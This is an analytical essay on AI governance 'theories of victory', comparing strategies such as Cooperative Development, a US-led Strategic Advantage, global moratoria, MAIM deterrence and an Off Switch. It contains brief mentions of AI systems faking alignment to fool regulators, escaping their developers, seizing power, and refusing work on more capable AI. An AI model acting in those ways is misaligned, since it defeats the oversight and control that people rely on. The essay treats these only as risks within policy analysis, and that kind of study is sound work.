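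To choose the right plan, planners have to know early enough which future they are in. Scenario planning was meant to get around unreliable forecasts, but forecasts that are too unreliable to base a strategy on may also be too unreliable for deciding when to switch plans. Katzke partly accepted this when he wrote that scenario planning should complement forecasting and help identify the right questions to forecast.

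Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A Leviathan always succeeds if alignment is easy and always fails if it is hard, and a moratorium does the reverse. Anyone who commits to one plan now has a 50% chance of success. Someone who waits for evidence that is right 60% of the time, then picks the matching plan, has a 60% chance. But preparing for both plans may weaken each. If it lowers the success rate of the right plan from 100% to 80%, the chance of success falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, slightly below the 50% from committing at the start.

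That loss is realistic for these two plans. A country that wants to be able to build a Leviathan has to stay ahead in AI, which would give its rivals good reason to doubt that it wants a moratorium. Negotiations also take years, so governments would have to begin them before anyone knew how hard alignment was.

Convergence Analysis recommended that people who cannot choose between theories look for measures that support several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening AI governance organisations. Conditional plans could then share their first steps. But these measures can still favour some theories over others. Aird had thought that greater government awareness could harm the theory in which companies lead, and a government that learns how powerful AI may become could decide to race.

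A set of if-then plans can be a single theory of victory if it identifies the signs that would trigger a switch between plans, gives reasons to expect those signs in time, and starts with steps that don't ruin the later options. The June post did none of this for its three candidates. It offered three partial theories and a standard for judging them, so a funder or government would still have to decide which one to prepare for.

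## Comparing strategies in reports, courses and forums, 2024 to 2026

Six months after the June post, Katzke helped write a longer piece, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024). It compared three strategies to assess which would be best depending on when transformative AI arrives and how difficult alignment is. The three writers published it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 December 2024. They drew on work on theories of victory but called their plans strategies. Several later writers also kept much of the idea but changed the name.

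### Three strategies

The authors took their strategies from a review of AI governance writing and from conversations with experts:

- Cooperative Development: governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead, and those developers use their lead to build defences and spread them through society.
- Strategic Advantage: the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build an aligned system that can stop everyone else's dangerous ones.
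- Global Moratorium: countries use control of computing power to slow or halt the most advanced development until alignment research and defences have caught up.

SammyDMartin and colleagues said that these strategies closely matched the candidates from Convergence Analysis, which were defensive acceleration, the AI Leviathan and a moratorium. They listed Buterin, Christiano, Karnofsky and the AI company Anthropic as supporters of Cooperative Development, and MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI as supporters of Global Moratorium. For Strategic Advantage they cited Hammond and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected powerful AI soon and thought the pressure to race was too strong to resist.

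Cooperative Development assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, so it depends on the time between the first responsible developer acquiring them and the first reckless one doing so. For example, a company with an AI system that finds software flaws could help hospitals and power stations fix theirs before criminals had a similar system. In Karnofsky's version, safe AI systems also take over valuable economic work, leaving less of it for unsafe systems to exploit. The plan fails if attack gets too far ahead of defence, or if one developer stops cooperating before the defences are ready. Sceptics of regulation would add that the rules may burden careful companies and miss the dangerous ones. In response, the authors cited aviation safety and nuclear non-proliferation, where they thought international rules had worked.

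Strategic Advantage deals with the spread of AI by keeping the most powerful systems in one project under government control. The project can change course quickly and do as much alignment work as its managers choose, without having to write standards for other companies. But if someone subverts the project, or it builds a misaligned system, there is no fallback. The race also pressures managers to cut alignment work, one of the project's supposed strengths.

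A moratorium would need convincing demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, alarming incidents that people survive, and a way for countries to check on one another. Its advocates say it may be easier than it looks, because chip controls build on existing export rules. Cooperative Development, they argue, has to keep many competitors safe at once during very fast progress. The authors still thought governments would be least willing to adopt a moratorium. They expected the most willingness for Cooperative Development, since in late 2024 the United States and Britain already had AI safety institutes and some reporting requirements. As precedents for a moratorium, they noted that countries had partly restrained nuclear and chemical weapons, and had done better with biological weapons and better still with human cloning, though they acknowledged that AI differs from all of these in important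 ways.

### Ratings by date and difficulty

SammyDMartin and colleagues put the two main unknowns on a map and marked which strategy they would prefer at each point. The first was the time until AI systems can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The second was a ten-point scale of alignment difficulty. At levels 1 to 3, existing methods are enough, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. From level 8 upwards they need something fundamentally new, or the problem has no solution. The ratings come out roughly as follows:

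| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with stricter rules, or Strategic Advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

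Short timelines count against Cooperative Development because they give regulators too little time and developers too much reason to race. Short timelines also favour attackers, because defenders have to get protection adopted across a whole society, usually by consent, while an attacker needs only a technology that works. Very hard alignment counts against racing because nobody could control the winner's system, whoever won. The authors called this a "suicide race". They thought cooperation might still be best if alignment was very hard but timelines were longer than 20 years, because researchers could make a breakthrough and people would have the benefits of AI in the meantime.

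The boundaries are least clear in the middle column. The abstract links Strategic Advantage to moderate difficulty, but the summary links it to easy alignment and short timelines. The authors said that moderate difficulty needed the most further work, partly because a system might pretend to be aligned and regulators would struggle to tell. This gap is serious because the middle column is also where people could most reasonably disagree about what to do.

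They went further than the June post by asking whether a planner could change strategy later. Governments could move from Cooperative Development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, or to Strategic Advantage by taking over the leading projects. Moving from Strategic Advantage back to Cooperative Development would be much harder, because an arms race is difficult to call off. Moving from a moratorium to Cooperative Development may be possible, but if chips keep improving during the ban, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends. Moving from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage seemed infeasible. Planners who are unsure therefore have a reason to begin with Cooperative Development, if they have time for it to work.

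### Choosing a strategy without knowing the answers

Every entry on the map depends on the planner knowing both the date and the difficulty. The authors also assumed that all three strategies were possible and that the reader had no prior preference, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. One commenter objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misalignment would be much worse than delay.

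Suppose that Cooperative Development ends in catastrophe 5% of the time if alignment is easy and 90% of the time if it is very hard. An attempt at a moratorium ends in catastrophe 10% of the time in the first case, because it may leave the world without defences, and 40% in the second. A planner who thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy gets these totals:

Cooperative Development: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

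Global Moratorium: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

If the planner expects to have plenty of time, the map's recommended strategy for the more likely case is Cooperative Development. But the moratorium is safer overall, and would remain so as long as the chance that alignment is very hard exceeded one in eleven.

An author replied that the ratings were conditional, and agreed that a moratorium would probably do better in a full calculation. But the author thought a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result, at least if alignment is feasible, because careful countries would lose their lead and the chance to build defences while someone else went ahead. If such failures raised the 40% in the example to 88%, the moratorium would be safer only when the chance of very hard alignment was above about 71%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely a moratorium is to fail and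 how bad the failure would be.

The same commenter thought Strategic Advantage made sense only for someone who was confident of winning the race and confident that the winner would use AI well. An aligned system in this sense does what its creator intends, which may not be ethical. The commenter preferred American control to Chinese control but said this alone did not come close to justifying a race. They thought it mattered more whether one controller, whoever it was, would be safer than many groups with the same capabilities.

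Other readers argued about enforcement. One compared controls on computing power to controls on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people use to make methamphetamine. Another replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets past the controls, which is tolerable for an illegal drug but not for something that could kill most of humanity with a single dose. The first reader answered that this would matter only once a few chips were enough to build superintelligence, probably many years after a multi-billion-dollar project could do it.

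### Whether a strategy is more concrete than a theory of victory

SammyDMartin and colleagues considered their strategies more concrete than theories of victory, because a strategy sets out what people in AI governance should do now and in the next few years. Any of the three strategies could succeed and make the world safer without guaranteeing existential security.

The distinction is reasonable but does not fit Convergence Analysis's definition, which already requires a strategy that prescribes action. The authors also needed some idea of a good end state to judge their strategies, so they ranked outcomes. Their first priority was to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing. Their second was to avoid a future stuck under authoritarian values, and their third was to avoid any unnecessary lock-in of values, even fairly good ones. The best outcome was a secure world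 in which moral and political progress could continue. This ranking is close to the June post's requirement that an end state be secure and keep humanity's options open.

### Nine strategic visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine plans instead of three. The four authors work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and their report probably dates from around the beginning of 2026. They define strategic visions as high-level views about how to get through the transition to a world with powerful AI successfully, which is nearly what Aird and Räuker meant by a theory of victory in their survey. The report's subtitle, *Mapping Pathways to Victory*, keeps only the word "victory" from that term. Maas had planned a comparison on this scale in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* but stopped before assessing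 any of his fifteen perspectives.

The visions differ in how and how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the countries with powerful AI relate to each other. Strategic Advantage involves heavy government control, one central project and one dominant country or alliance. A planner could keep the first two features and change the third, so that the United States and China each had a national project and neither could dominate the other. The two plans might look alike within the US government, but peace would depend on American superiority in the first and on rough equality with China in the second.

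Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three risks:

- a takeover by powerful misaligned AI systems
- wars that result from competition over AI
- the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power in its own hands

Each of the nine visions gets four ratings, coloured green, yellow or red, with red for high risk or low feasibility. The authors call these 36 judgements subjective. Rating feasibility separately improves on the earlier map, which assumed that every strategy was possible, because a reader can see at once if a vision would be safe but hard to bring about. The colours are too coarse to show much more. Two visions could both be red for feasibility even if one had a 10% chance of happening and the other 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a funder.

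The choice of risks also affects which plans look good. SammyDMartin and colleagues focused on misalignment, war and catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists. The new report rates concentration of power instead of misuse. One of the best arguments for a single government project is that it keeps dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and one of its worst faults is the power it gives to whoever runs it. The report's three risk ratings include concentration of power but not protection from terrorists, so a centralised plan will tend to look worse on them than it would in a comparison that included misuse.

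### Two policy objectives

After rating the visions, Delaney and colleagues ask how desirable various policy objectives would be under each. They aim to help people in policy see where their work fits and find objectives useful under many visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers, for example, would be desirable under almost every vision.

Model theft could undermine each of the three strategies from 2024. Under Cooperative Development, a stolen model could give reckless developers the same capabilities before the defences were ready. Under Strategic Advantage, the theft would give the rival country much of what the leader had raced to build. During a moratorium, it could give a secret project a head start. People who favour different strategies can therefore support the same security measures. An exception might be a strategy that relied on knowledge spreading quickly enough to stop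 anyone getting far ahead, because leaks would help it spread.

The value of a larger American lead over China depends more on which vision is chosen. A larger lead is very valuable in a plan that relies on the United States developing advanced AI first and setting the terms. Delaney and colleagues find it less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power, because it could upset that balance.

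The choice of vision can matter even if the lead never does any harm. Suppose better security is worth 3 points under every vision. A larger lead is worth 1 point under the balance-of-power visions and 4 points under the rest. If a funder gives the balance-of-power visions a combined weight of q, the lead is worth

4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

The lead scores higher than security only if q is below one third. It ranks first at q = 0.2, with a score of 3.4, and second at q = 0.5, with a score of 2.5. In Aird's example, a change of weights could turn export controls from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. Here the scores stay positive and only the ranking changes, but a funder with limited money might still make a different grant.

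### Cruxes about AI and power

Delaney and colleagues then discuss "cruxes", uncertain facts that affect how achievable and desirable each vision is, such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform relations between states. Someone's views on the cruxes help determine which vision they prefer, and that vision determines which policies they want. Two people who disagree about the American lead can trace their reasoning back through these steps to find the source of their disagreement.

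Their disagreement may depend on whether AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine in which it can, and in which advanced AI would let its owner build new weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. The paper quotes Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems improved themselves very quickly.

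Someone who accepts this could strongly want the lead or strongly fear it. The same paper quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that a state with a monopoly on such power could build an unshakable totalitarian regime. Another worry is that no state would hold the advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals and may seize power, so using them to dominate other countries may be a fundamentally flawed plan. The agenda asks whether an American national project could aim for one specific capability, which might let the project keep its AI systems weaker and less dangerous. It also asks which uses of AI, other than automating AI research, could bring strategic advantages with less risk of extinction.

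If AI improves slowly and spreads easily, a few months' lead is worth little, and the argument over it matters far less. Evidence about the pace of progress could therefore settle some policy disputes, but not all of them, because people also differ in how much American dominance they would accept in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

### "Visions of Victory" in the classroom

BlueDot Impact teaches the nine visions in its AI governance course, under the topic *Visions of Victory* in the third unit, "The Proposal Landscape". The main readings are the report by Delaney and colleagues and one on the assumptions behind governance proposals. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, the post in which Convergence Analysis defined the phrase, is optional, so students can compare several ways of winning without studying the definition.

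The notes from BlueDot Impact express doubt about whether a theory of victory is action-oriented enough, which suggests why the newer report might suit a course better. They have separate headings for what "we want" from an endgame, a strategy, a theory of victory and interventions. They also discuss other existential risks and state a preference for plans in which AI would help with biosafety and nuclear security.

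The doubt applies to the three candidates, though not to the post's definition. Someone who has just finished a course and wants a job in AI policy would learn little from the AI Leviathan about where to apply. Delaney and colleagues connect their visions to policy objectives that such a person could work on, such as cybersecurity.

### Sociotechnical victory

Forum writers also used "victory" in new phrases. Douglas called his plan to improve society's collective reasoning a "path to victory" and its goal a "sociotechnical victory". He thought people could make progress in small steps, often by building useful tools without waiting for anyone's agreement. Better reasoning would help society improve its reasoning further, and could let it put off the alignment problem for as long as necessary. One difficulty he listed was that governments would have to become strong enough to prevent dangerous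 uses of technology while voters gained enough oversight to prevent a dictatorship. Another was that some people would knowingly accept a risk of misalignment if faster medical research might save their families.

Readers questioned the causal claim. One asked why the result wouldn't be a few well-coordinated factions, each peaceful internally but wrong about something crucial, and all "at each other's throats". Another said that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to improve decisions enormously, but in practice it had made things both better and worse. Douglas expected existing language models to have the same mixed effect by default, but he saw some advantages over the internet. A few companies hold most of the power over AI, so it may be easier to steer, and their leaders are at least somewhat worried about causing extinction. Making the most powerful decision-makers better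 informed would also help, even if not everyone used the tools.

A commenter thought society would never reach a point where it was permanently safe, because the work of improving its reasoning never ends. Douglas agreed that the realistic goal was a tipping point after which people could keep solving problems as they arose. This end state is more plausible, but it keeps humanity safe only as long as people continue that work.

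### Wei Dai's victory condition

In 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, proposed an alternative "victory condition" in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. The phrase is familiar from board and video games, where it means what a player has to achieve to win. His version has a short causal chain:

1. Developers build AI systems of nearly human ability that are aligned.
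2. People deliberately make these systems better at high-level strategy.
3. The systems conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, is too dangerous at current levels of skill in alignment, philosophy and strategy.
4. They help people to bring about a worldwide pause, by advice, argument or other work.

Dai had earlier focused on another "victory path", in which people made AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide humanity through the whole transition. He now thought this might be too hard. Training AI systems in strategy has some of the same problems, since grand plans get little real-world feedback and people have to judge the results. But the aim is clearer, and developers can build on simpler strategic skills, which are easier to train.

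Others had suggested that AI systems should refuse to work on more capable AI. Dai doubted that this would last, because a company would see refusal as a fault and could probably train it away. In his plan, the systems work with people rather than defy them. He warned that the whole plan depends on the first step, because making misaligned systems better at strategy could help them take over.

Commenters mostly objected to the later steps. One said that plenty of people already understood the danger of building superintelligence now and lacked only the power to coordinate the world. This commenter thought AI systems might eventually have that power, but mainly in futures where they had already taken over, and worried that companies would train their systems to be biased against accurate assessments of the risk. Another thought an AI system could improve itself a great deal while remaining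 reasonably safe by its own standards, and so might see no need for a pause. A more hopeful reader thought humanity could coordinate around AI advice if people had good reason to trust their AI advisers and the advisers shared reliable methods of reasoning. This would require audits and institutions as well as more capable models.

The post is only a few paragraphs long, but readers can check its causal claim step by step, which few of the longer theories allow. Dai offers the plan to people who are fairly confident about aligning the first systems but worried about superintelligence and the unsolved philosophical problems. The end state is less satisfactory than the causal claim, because a pause leaves all of those problems for later. By MIRI's standard, the pause would end the acute risk period only if it lasted long enough for people to gain the knowledge they needed.

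### A path without a destination

*Path to Victory* (Leong, 2026) has the most confident title but the least specific plan. Leong posted it on 29 March after co-leading an AI safety fellowship in Sydney. The quotation marks are part of the plan's name, which he thought was important.

Leong began by setting aside the step that most definitions of a theory of victory put first, which is defining the problem. At a retreat the year before, a group had spent a long time trying to define its problem and failed. Leong thought that agreeing on an exact definition would probably do more harm than good, because the community might neglect some danger that the definition left out. He also thought that no central authority would ever divide up the work, and that having one would probably make matters worse.

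Leong's alternative was to rely on two kinds of people. A few would take "heroic responsibility" for the whole problem, making sure that someone solved any part nobody else was going to solve. Everyone else should choose one thing they could do well and treat the results as building blocks for others. Leong said he was not capable of the first role himself. For the plan to work, more people would have to consider that role and be honest about whether they could bear it, and training programmes would have to prepare some of them for it. Both groups would need to choose their work strategically, review it from time to time, and be open about what they had failed to cover. Otherwise a vital gap might stay open because everyone believed somebody was filling it.

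A commenter did not understand the plan and posted a critique written with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the critique, a pause or a set of layered defences specifies who should do what and why it would help, but the post only describes how plans might emerge, so a reader could follow all its advice and still not know what to do about AI risk. Leong replied that "meta-plan" might be more precise, but that "plan" was not a technical term. He added that starting from a meta-plan could take more work and still lead to a better strategy, and that it was debatable whether victory depends more on details or process.

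He had already added some AI-generated criticisms himself. One was that people who define the problem differently may work against each other as well as leave gaps. For example, someone worried about losing control of AI may want companies to keep their methods secret, while someone worried about concentrated power may want them published. The criticism he found most persuasive was that the plan would have been great in 2022.

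The critique in the comments is right about what the post lacks, and one of the post's footnotes shows why it matters. Leong borrows a distinction between walls, which gain from every extra block, and bridges, which are useless until complete. If AI safety is more like a bridge, the people with heroic responsibility need to know which pieces it requires before they can see which are missing. To know that, they would need an account of the goal, which the post leaves them to find for themselves.

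## Whether the phrase improved planning

A plan can contain the phrase "theory of victory" and still be a poor plan, so counting uses of the phrase would not show whether it helped anyone. Better planning would show up in four ways:

- **An end state specific enough to fail.** "AI goes well" never clearly fails, whereas "no country trains a system above an agreed limit" fails on the day somebody does.
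- **A causal path with its weak links named.** Someone who wants a treaty should say which step is most likely to break, such as getting China to sign, and what would happen then.
- **Conflicts between strategies in plain view.** If one plan makes another harder, readers of either should be able to see it.
- **A changed decision.** A funder turns down a grant, or a researcher switches projects, because of what the exercise turned up.

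A document can pass the first three tests without affecting anyone. The last test matters most and is the hardest to check from outside.

### What supporters can claim

In a list of ways to approach AI strategy published by the research group AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman (2023) described how he uses the idea. He imagines a future that goes well, looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for whatever made it go well, and asks how to bring them about. The planner also has to define "going well" if nobody has done so already.

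His example is the race between AI companies, which people commonly treat as inevitable. On some views, winning would be bad even for the winner, so a company that understood the danger would have no reason to race. A planner who accepts this would add "AI companies appreciate the risk" to the conditions for victory, and might spend more effort on persuading companies of the danger.

Defining victory can also affect which futures people prepare for. Stein-Perlman tentatively suggested favouring futures in which the chance of victory, p, is close to 50%. If each extra unit of preparation raises the log-odds of victory by the same amount, its effect on p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Relative to that maximum, the effect is

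4p(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 50%, 0.36 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.04 when p is 1%. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a decade but only a 50% chance of reaching existential security. Extra work would change the chance of victory nearly three times as much under the stricter definition. The formula is rough because it assumes that every future ends in either victory or doom. It also misleads anyone who averages very different cases. An even mix of a future that is 99% safe and one that is 1% safe averages 50%, but extra work achieves little in either.

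Supporters can also say that comparing end states exposes incompatible aims. Convergence Analysis suspected in 2024 that such conflicts existed but gave no example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) provided a good one. It proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries would hold back from dangerous AI development because their rivals could sabotage it.

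In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team point out that this arrangement requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and interfere with it. An American national project, by contrast, would need security that other governments cannot break. Cybersecurity that is too good could therefore undermine MAIM, even though Delaney and colleagues found better cybersecurity desirable under almost every strategic vision. Supporters of the phrase hoped to find conflicts like this one, but Barnett and Scher found it by comparing "scenarios".

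### What sceptics can answer

Theories of victory were one of ten frames on Stein-Perlman's list. The others were making a plan, looking for overlooked useful actions, setting intermediate goals, modelling threats, developing policies, spreading helpful ideas, exploring and forecasting, nearcasting (planning for transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's), and working out where effort has the most leverage. Stein-Perlman knew of no great sources on theories of victory, and his only example was *What success looks like*, which had called its scenarios success stories.

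Some of the other frames overlap with "theory of victory". Under "making a plan", Stein-Perlman described a playbook that matches each set of observations about the world to a plan. This is close to the set of if-then plans that Convergence Analysis later wanted from a robust theory of victory. Convergence Analysis mentioned success stories in a footnote, calling them "related (though distinct)" without explaining the distinction. Stein-Perlman also thought the field did too much unfocused exploration. Although he knew the term "theory of victory", he used the older term when he suggested that researchers would often benefit from focusing on a "theory of change".

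Another writer on AI safety made much of the same argument as the phrase's supporters, but without military terms. The writer argued that failures are easier to describe than successes, so people tend to work against one failure at a time and may never ask what solving the whole problem would involve. For example, researchers who learned to give an AI system any values they liked would still have to choose the values. The writer thought visions of success were also more controversial and easier to criticise, which may explain why people publish so few.

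Working backwards from victory is not always the best way to plan. Stein-Perlman argued that someone with a magical superpower should start by asking what the power could do, rather than picking a goal and then trying to apply the power to it. The same holds for an organisation with unusual skills. A team that knows how to locate AI chips may learn more by asking which governments would use that information than by describing an ideal treaty. Stein-Perlman considered starting from abilities a complement to backward planning, which can identify necessary work that no existing team is equipped to do.

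The word "victory" suggests an enemy and a final moment of winning. *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance*, an article in The Strategist, contrasts AI with the space race and finds "no definitive finish line" in AI development. The article is about rivalry between countries. Its point is a weaker objection to a theory of victory that aims at existential security, because people have to maintain that condition, than to plans that treat the first aligned superintelligence as the end point.

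The phrase's suggestion of an enemy is harder to remove. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness, put "Strategic Victory" in the title of a 2024 report. An official used to that meaning of "victory" could easily assume that a theory of victory for AI is a plan to beat China. There is no good evidence that anyone has made this mistake.

The sceptics are largely right that the idea already existed under other names. But people using those names did not reliably describe a safe end state, and most of the stories in *What success looks like* left humanity still in danger. A term that implies an end state could be a useful reminder to describe one, even if it adds no new method.

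### The four follow-ups

Convergence Analysis ended its June 2024 post by asking for four kinds of further work. Other people did some of each, but few of them credited the concept:

| Request | Closest work found | Credit to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Propose new theories of victory | Hendrycks and colleagues on MAIM; Douglas on societal uplift; Dai on strategic competence | No clear credit; Douglas and Dai use the word "victory" |
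| Evaluate one theory thoroughly | Katzke and Futerman on a race to superintelligence | They cite the February post on scenario planning but do not use the phrase |
| Study which theories are compatible | SammyDMartin and colleagues; Delaney and colleagues; Barnett and Scher | Explicit in the first; only "victory" in the title of the second; indirect in the third |
| Map the theories of different actors | Partial maps by several writers | Explicit only in SammyDMartin and colleagues |

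MAIM is the most developed of the new theories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the strategies nations developed for nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher, who discuss a similar arrangement, explain that it is stable only if countries can detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a rival needs to secretly get past the permitted level of AI. If spies take four months to find a project and saboteurs take two more to stop it, a breakout time of a year is long enough, but deterrence fails if better algorithms cut it to five months. Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, and could detect projects sooner by agreeing to inspections, but the result would look much like an international agreement to halt AI. Even a stable balance would not stop countries from rushing to superintelligence for economic reasons and losing control of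 it.

MAIM also received close scrutiny from David Abecassis of MIRI, who wrote about the changes it would need to work as deterrence, and from Oscar Delaney, who reviewed it in a memo. People can evidently propose and criticise a theory of victory without calling it one.

The most thorough evaluation of a single route is by Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which for one country are:

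| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(In the table they printed, the 0 and the 2 appear to be the wrong way round. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice even against a rival who races, which contradicts their text.)

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when

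10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

So a country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still prevent a race. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be more than 50% confident. If racing alone were worth 12, it would prefer to race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

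The weakest point is therefore how leaders judge the payoff from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoff is poor because racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy at home, but a confident leader could disagree. In another of their examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the second figure below 10% or led American leaders to conclude that the first was too low.

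Barnett and Scher added to the study of compatibilities by marking which research questions matter in which scenarios. Work on preventing the spread of AI technology, for example, would help both an American national project and an international halt. They named the analysis by SammyDMartin and colleagues as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own. That analysis had compared its strategies with the theories of victory from Convergence Analysis, so the idea passed from the June post to MIRI in two steps, though by then it was no longer called a "theory of victory". Katzke worked on both the post and the analysis, so in the first step he was partly building on his own work.

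The map of actors' theories is the least complete. Besides the lists of supporters in SammyDMartin and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman sorted prominent people into two camps. Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued in 2024 for democracies to get ahead, while Aguirre and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among those who stressed the dangers and the need for cooperation. Some proposals in the second camp went as far as a single international project or a worldwide moratorium, and Katzke and Futerman cited *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, as an example. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts views by what people expect AI to make possible, not by what they would count as winning. *Advanced AI governance* connects policy priorities to theories of change.

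All of these descriptions come from outsiders. Barnett and Scher found earlier accounts of the scenarios so vague that they warned they might have misrepresented people's positions, and they asked for corrections. The 2022 survey had asked people directly, but it asked about their individual views and took place before ChatGPT was released.

Maas might have supplied the missing map in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, but a reader who had found the series helpful said it seemed to have stopped after the second post. Another reader first tried to decide which perspectives were true, but later thought it more useful to adopt each one in turn and see what ideas it produced. That reader found even the bare list of perspectives somewhat useful.

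### Plans that do not use the phrase

If the phrase improved planning, plans that use it should do better on the four tests than plans without it. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 method, nearcasting, is an early comparison. As Stein-Perlman applies it, a planner pictures a near future in which someone could build powerful AI, and asks what the goals should be, who could take important actions and what would make those actions possible. The planner then considers how the real future might differ. Karnofsky imagined a leading AI company called Magma, which could reduce the pressure to race by merging with rivals or letting them own shares in it. The Magma example is specific about actions, but nearcasting leaves the planner to choose the end state.

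Barnett and Scher have a clearer goal. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, even if they do not yet agree to use it. They expect a halt to go through up to three stages:

1. Governments deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developers.
2. A short pause, lasting months or years, gives them time to set up lasting controls. The United States might begin alone if its lead over China were large enough.
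3. A long moratorium, possibly lasting decades, continues until researchers have justified confidence that development can resume safely.

They acknowledge that winning over decision-makers is the most difficult hurdle. Controls on computing power may weaken as algorithms improve or as countries learn to make their own chips, and someone could abuse the Off Switch for authoritarian ends. Plans for an Off Switch also lack a concrete design. They rate the halt as having a low risk of lost control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad future. They rate an American national project as high risk on everything except misuse. They already favoured a halt, but they also list "not a complete strategy" among its faults, because it leaves open how humanity would develop AI afterwards. For every scenario they ask what a successful end state would be, which is the central question of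 a theory of victory.

Katzke and Futerman describe a narrower end state, in which states verifiably refrain from building superintelligence and make separate agreements about less capable military systems. They expect satellites to spot the huge data centres that a secret project would need, but concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power. They see political will as a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

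The scores below compare these plans with the three candidates in the June post. They are judgements, and another reader might disagree with several of them.

| Plan | End state that could fail | Weak links named | Conflicts exposed | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates from Convergence Analysis (uses the phrase) | Yes, though the numerical standard is loose | Partly | Partly | None found |
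| Karnofsky's nearcasting | No, the method leaves it open | Partly | No | None found |
| Treaty proposed by Katzke and Futerman | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Halt proposed by Barnett and Scher | Partly, because what follows is open | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

The plan that uses the phrase is more definite about the end state than nearcasting or the halt, but less thorough about weak links and conflicts than the two later plans. This fits the idea that the phrase draws attention to the end state more than to how to reach it, but four plans are far too few to establish that. Only one of them uses the phrase, and even if the phrase made no difference, that plan would have a one-in-four chance of ranking in any given place.

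The plans also differ in ways unrelated to vocabulary. Barnett and Scher wrote a long research agenda with about 400 questions, so they had much more room for weak links than a forum post that covered three theories and the history of nuclear weapons. The plans aren't independent of one another either, and someone who left out the phrase may still have learned from people who used it. Katzke worked on two of the plans, and Barnett and Scher drew on a third piece he helped write. They also thank Max Räuker, who worked on both *What success looks like* and the 2022 survey, in their acknowledgements.

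### Published effects and private decisions

The published effects are modest. The analysis by SammyDMartin and colleagues and the optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* show that people read the June post and thought it worth sharing, but neither shows that anyone chose differently because of it.

The notes from BlueDot Impact come closer to a real decision. Their author compared a theory of victory with "what we want from a strategy", apparently to gather ideas for the organisation's own planning, but the notes do not record a choice.

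The agenda by Barnett and Scher has the clearest link to later work of any plan, but it did not use the phrase. Barnett and Scher expected to choose their team's future projects from the agenda's list, which included the question of what international agreements could support a pause. The same year, Scher and others at MIRI drafted such an agreement. Even in this case, it is uncertain whether the agenda led to the draft, because MIRI had begun moving towards policy in 2023 and the agenda may have recorded a decision its staff had already made.

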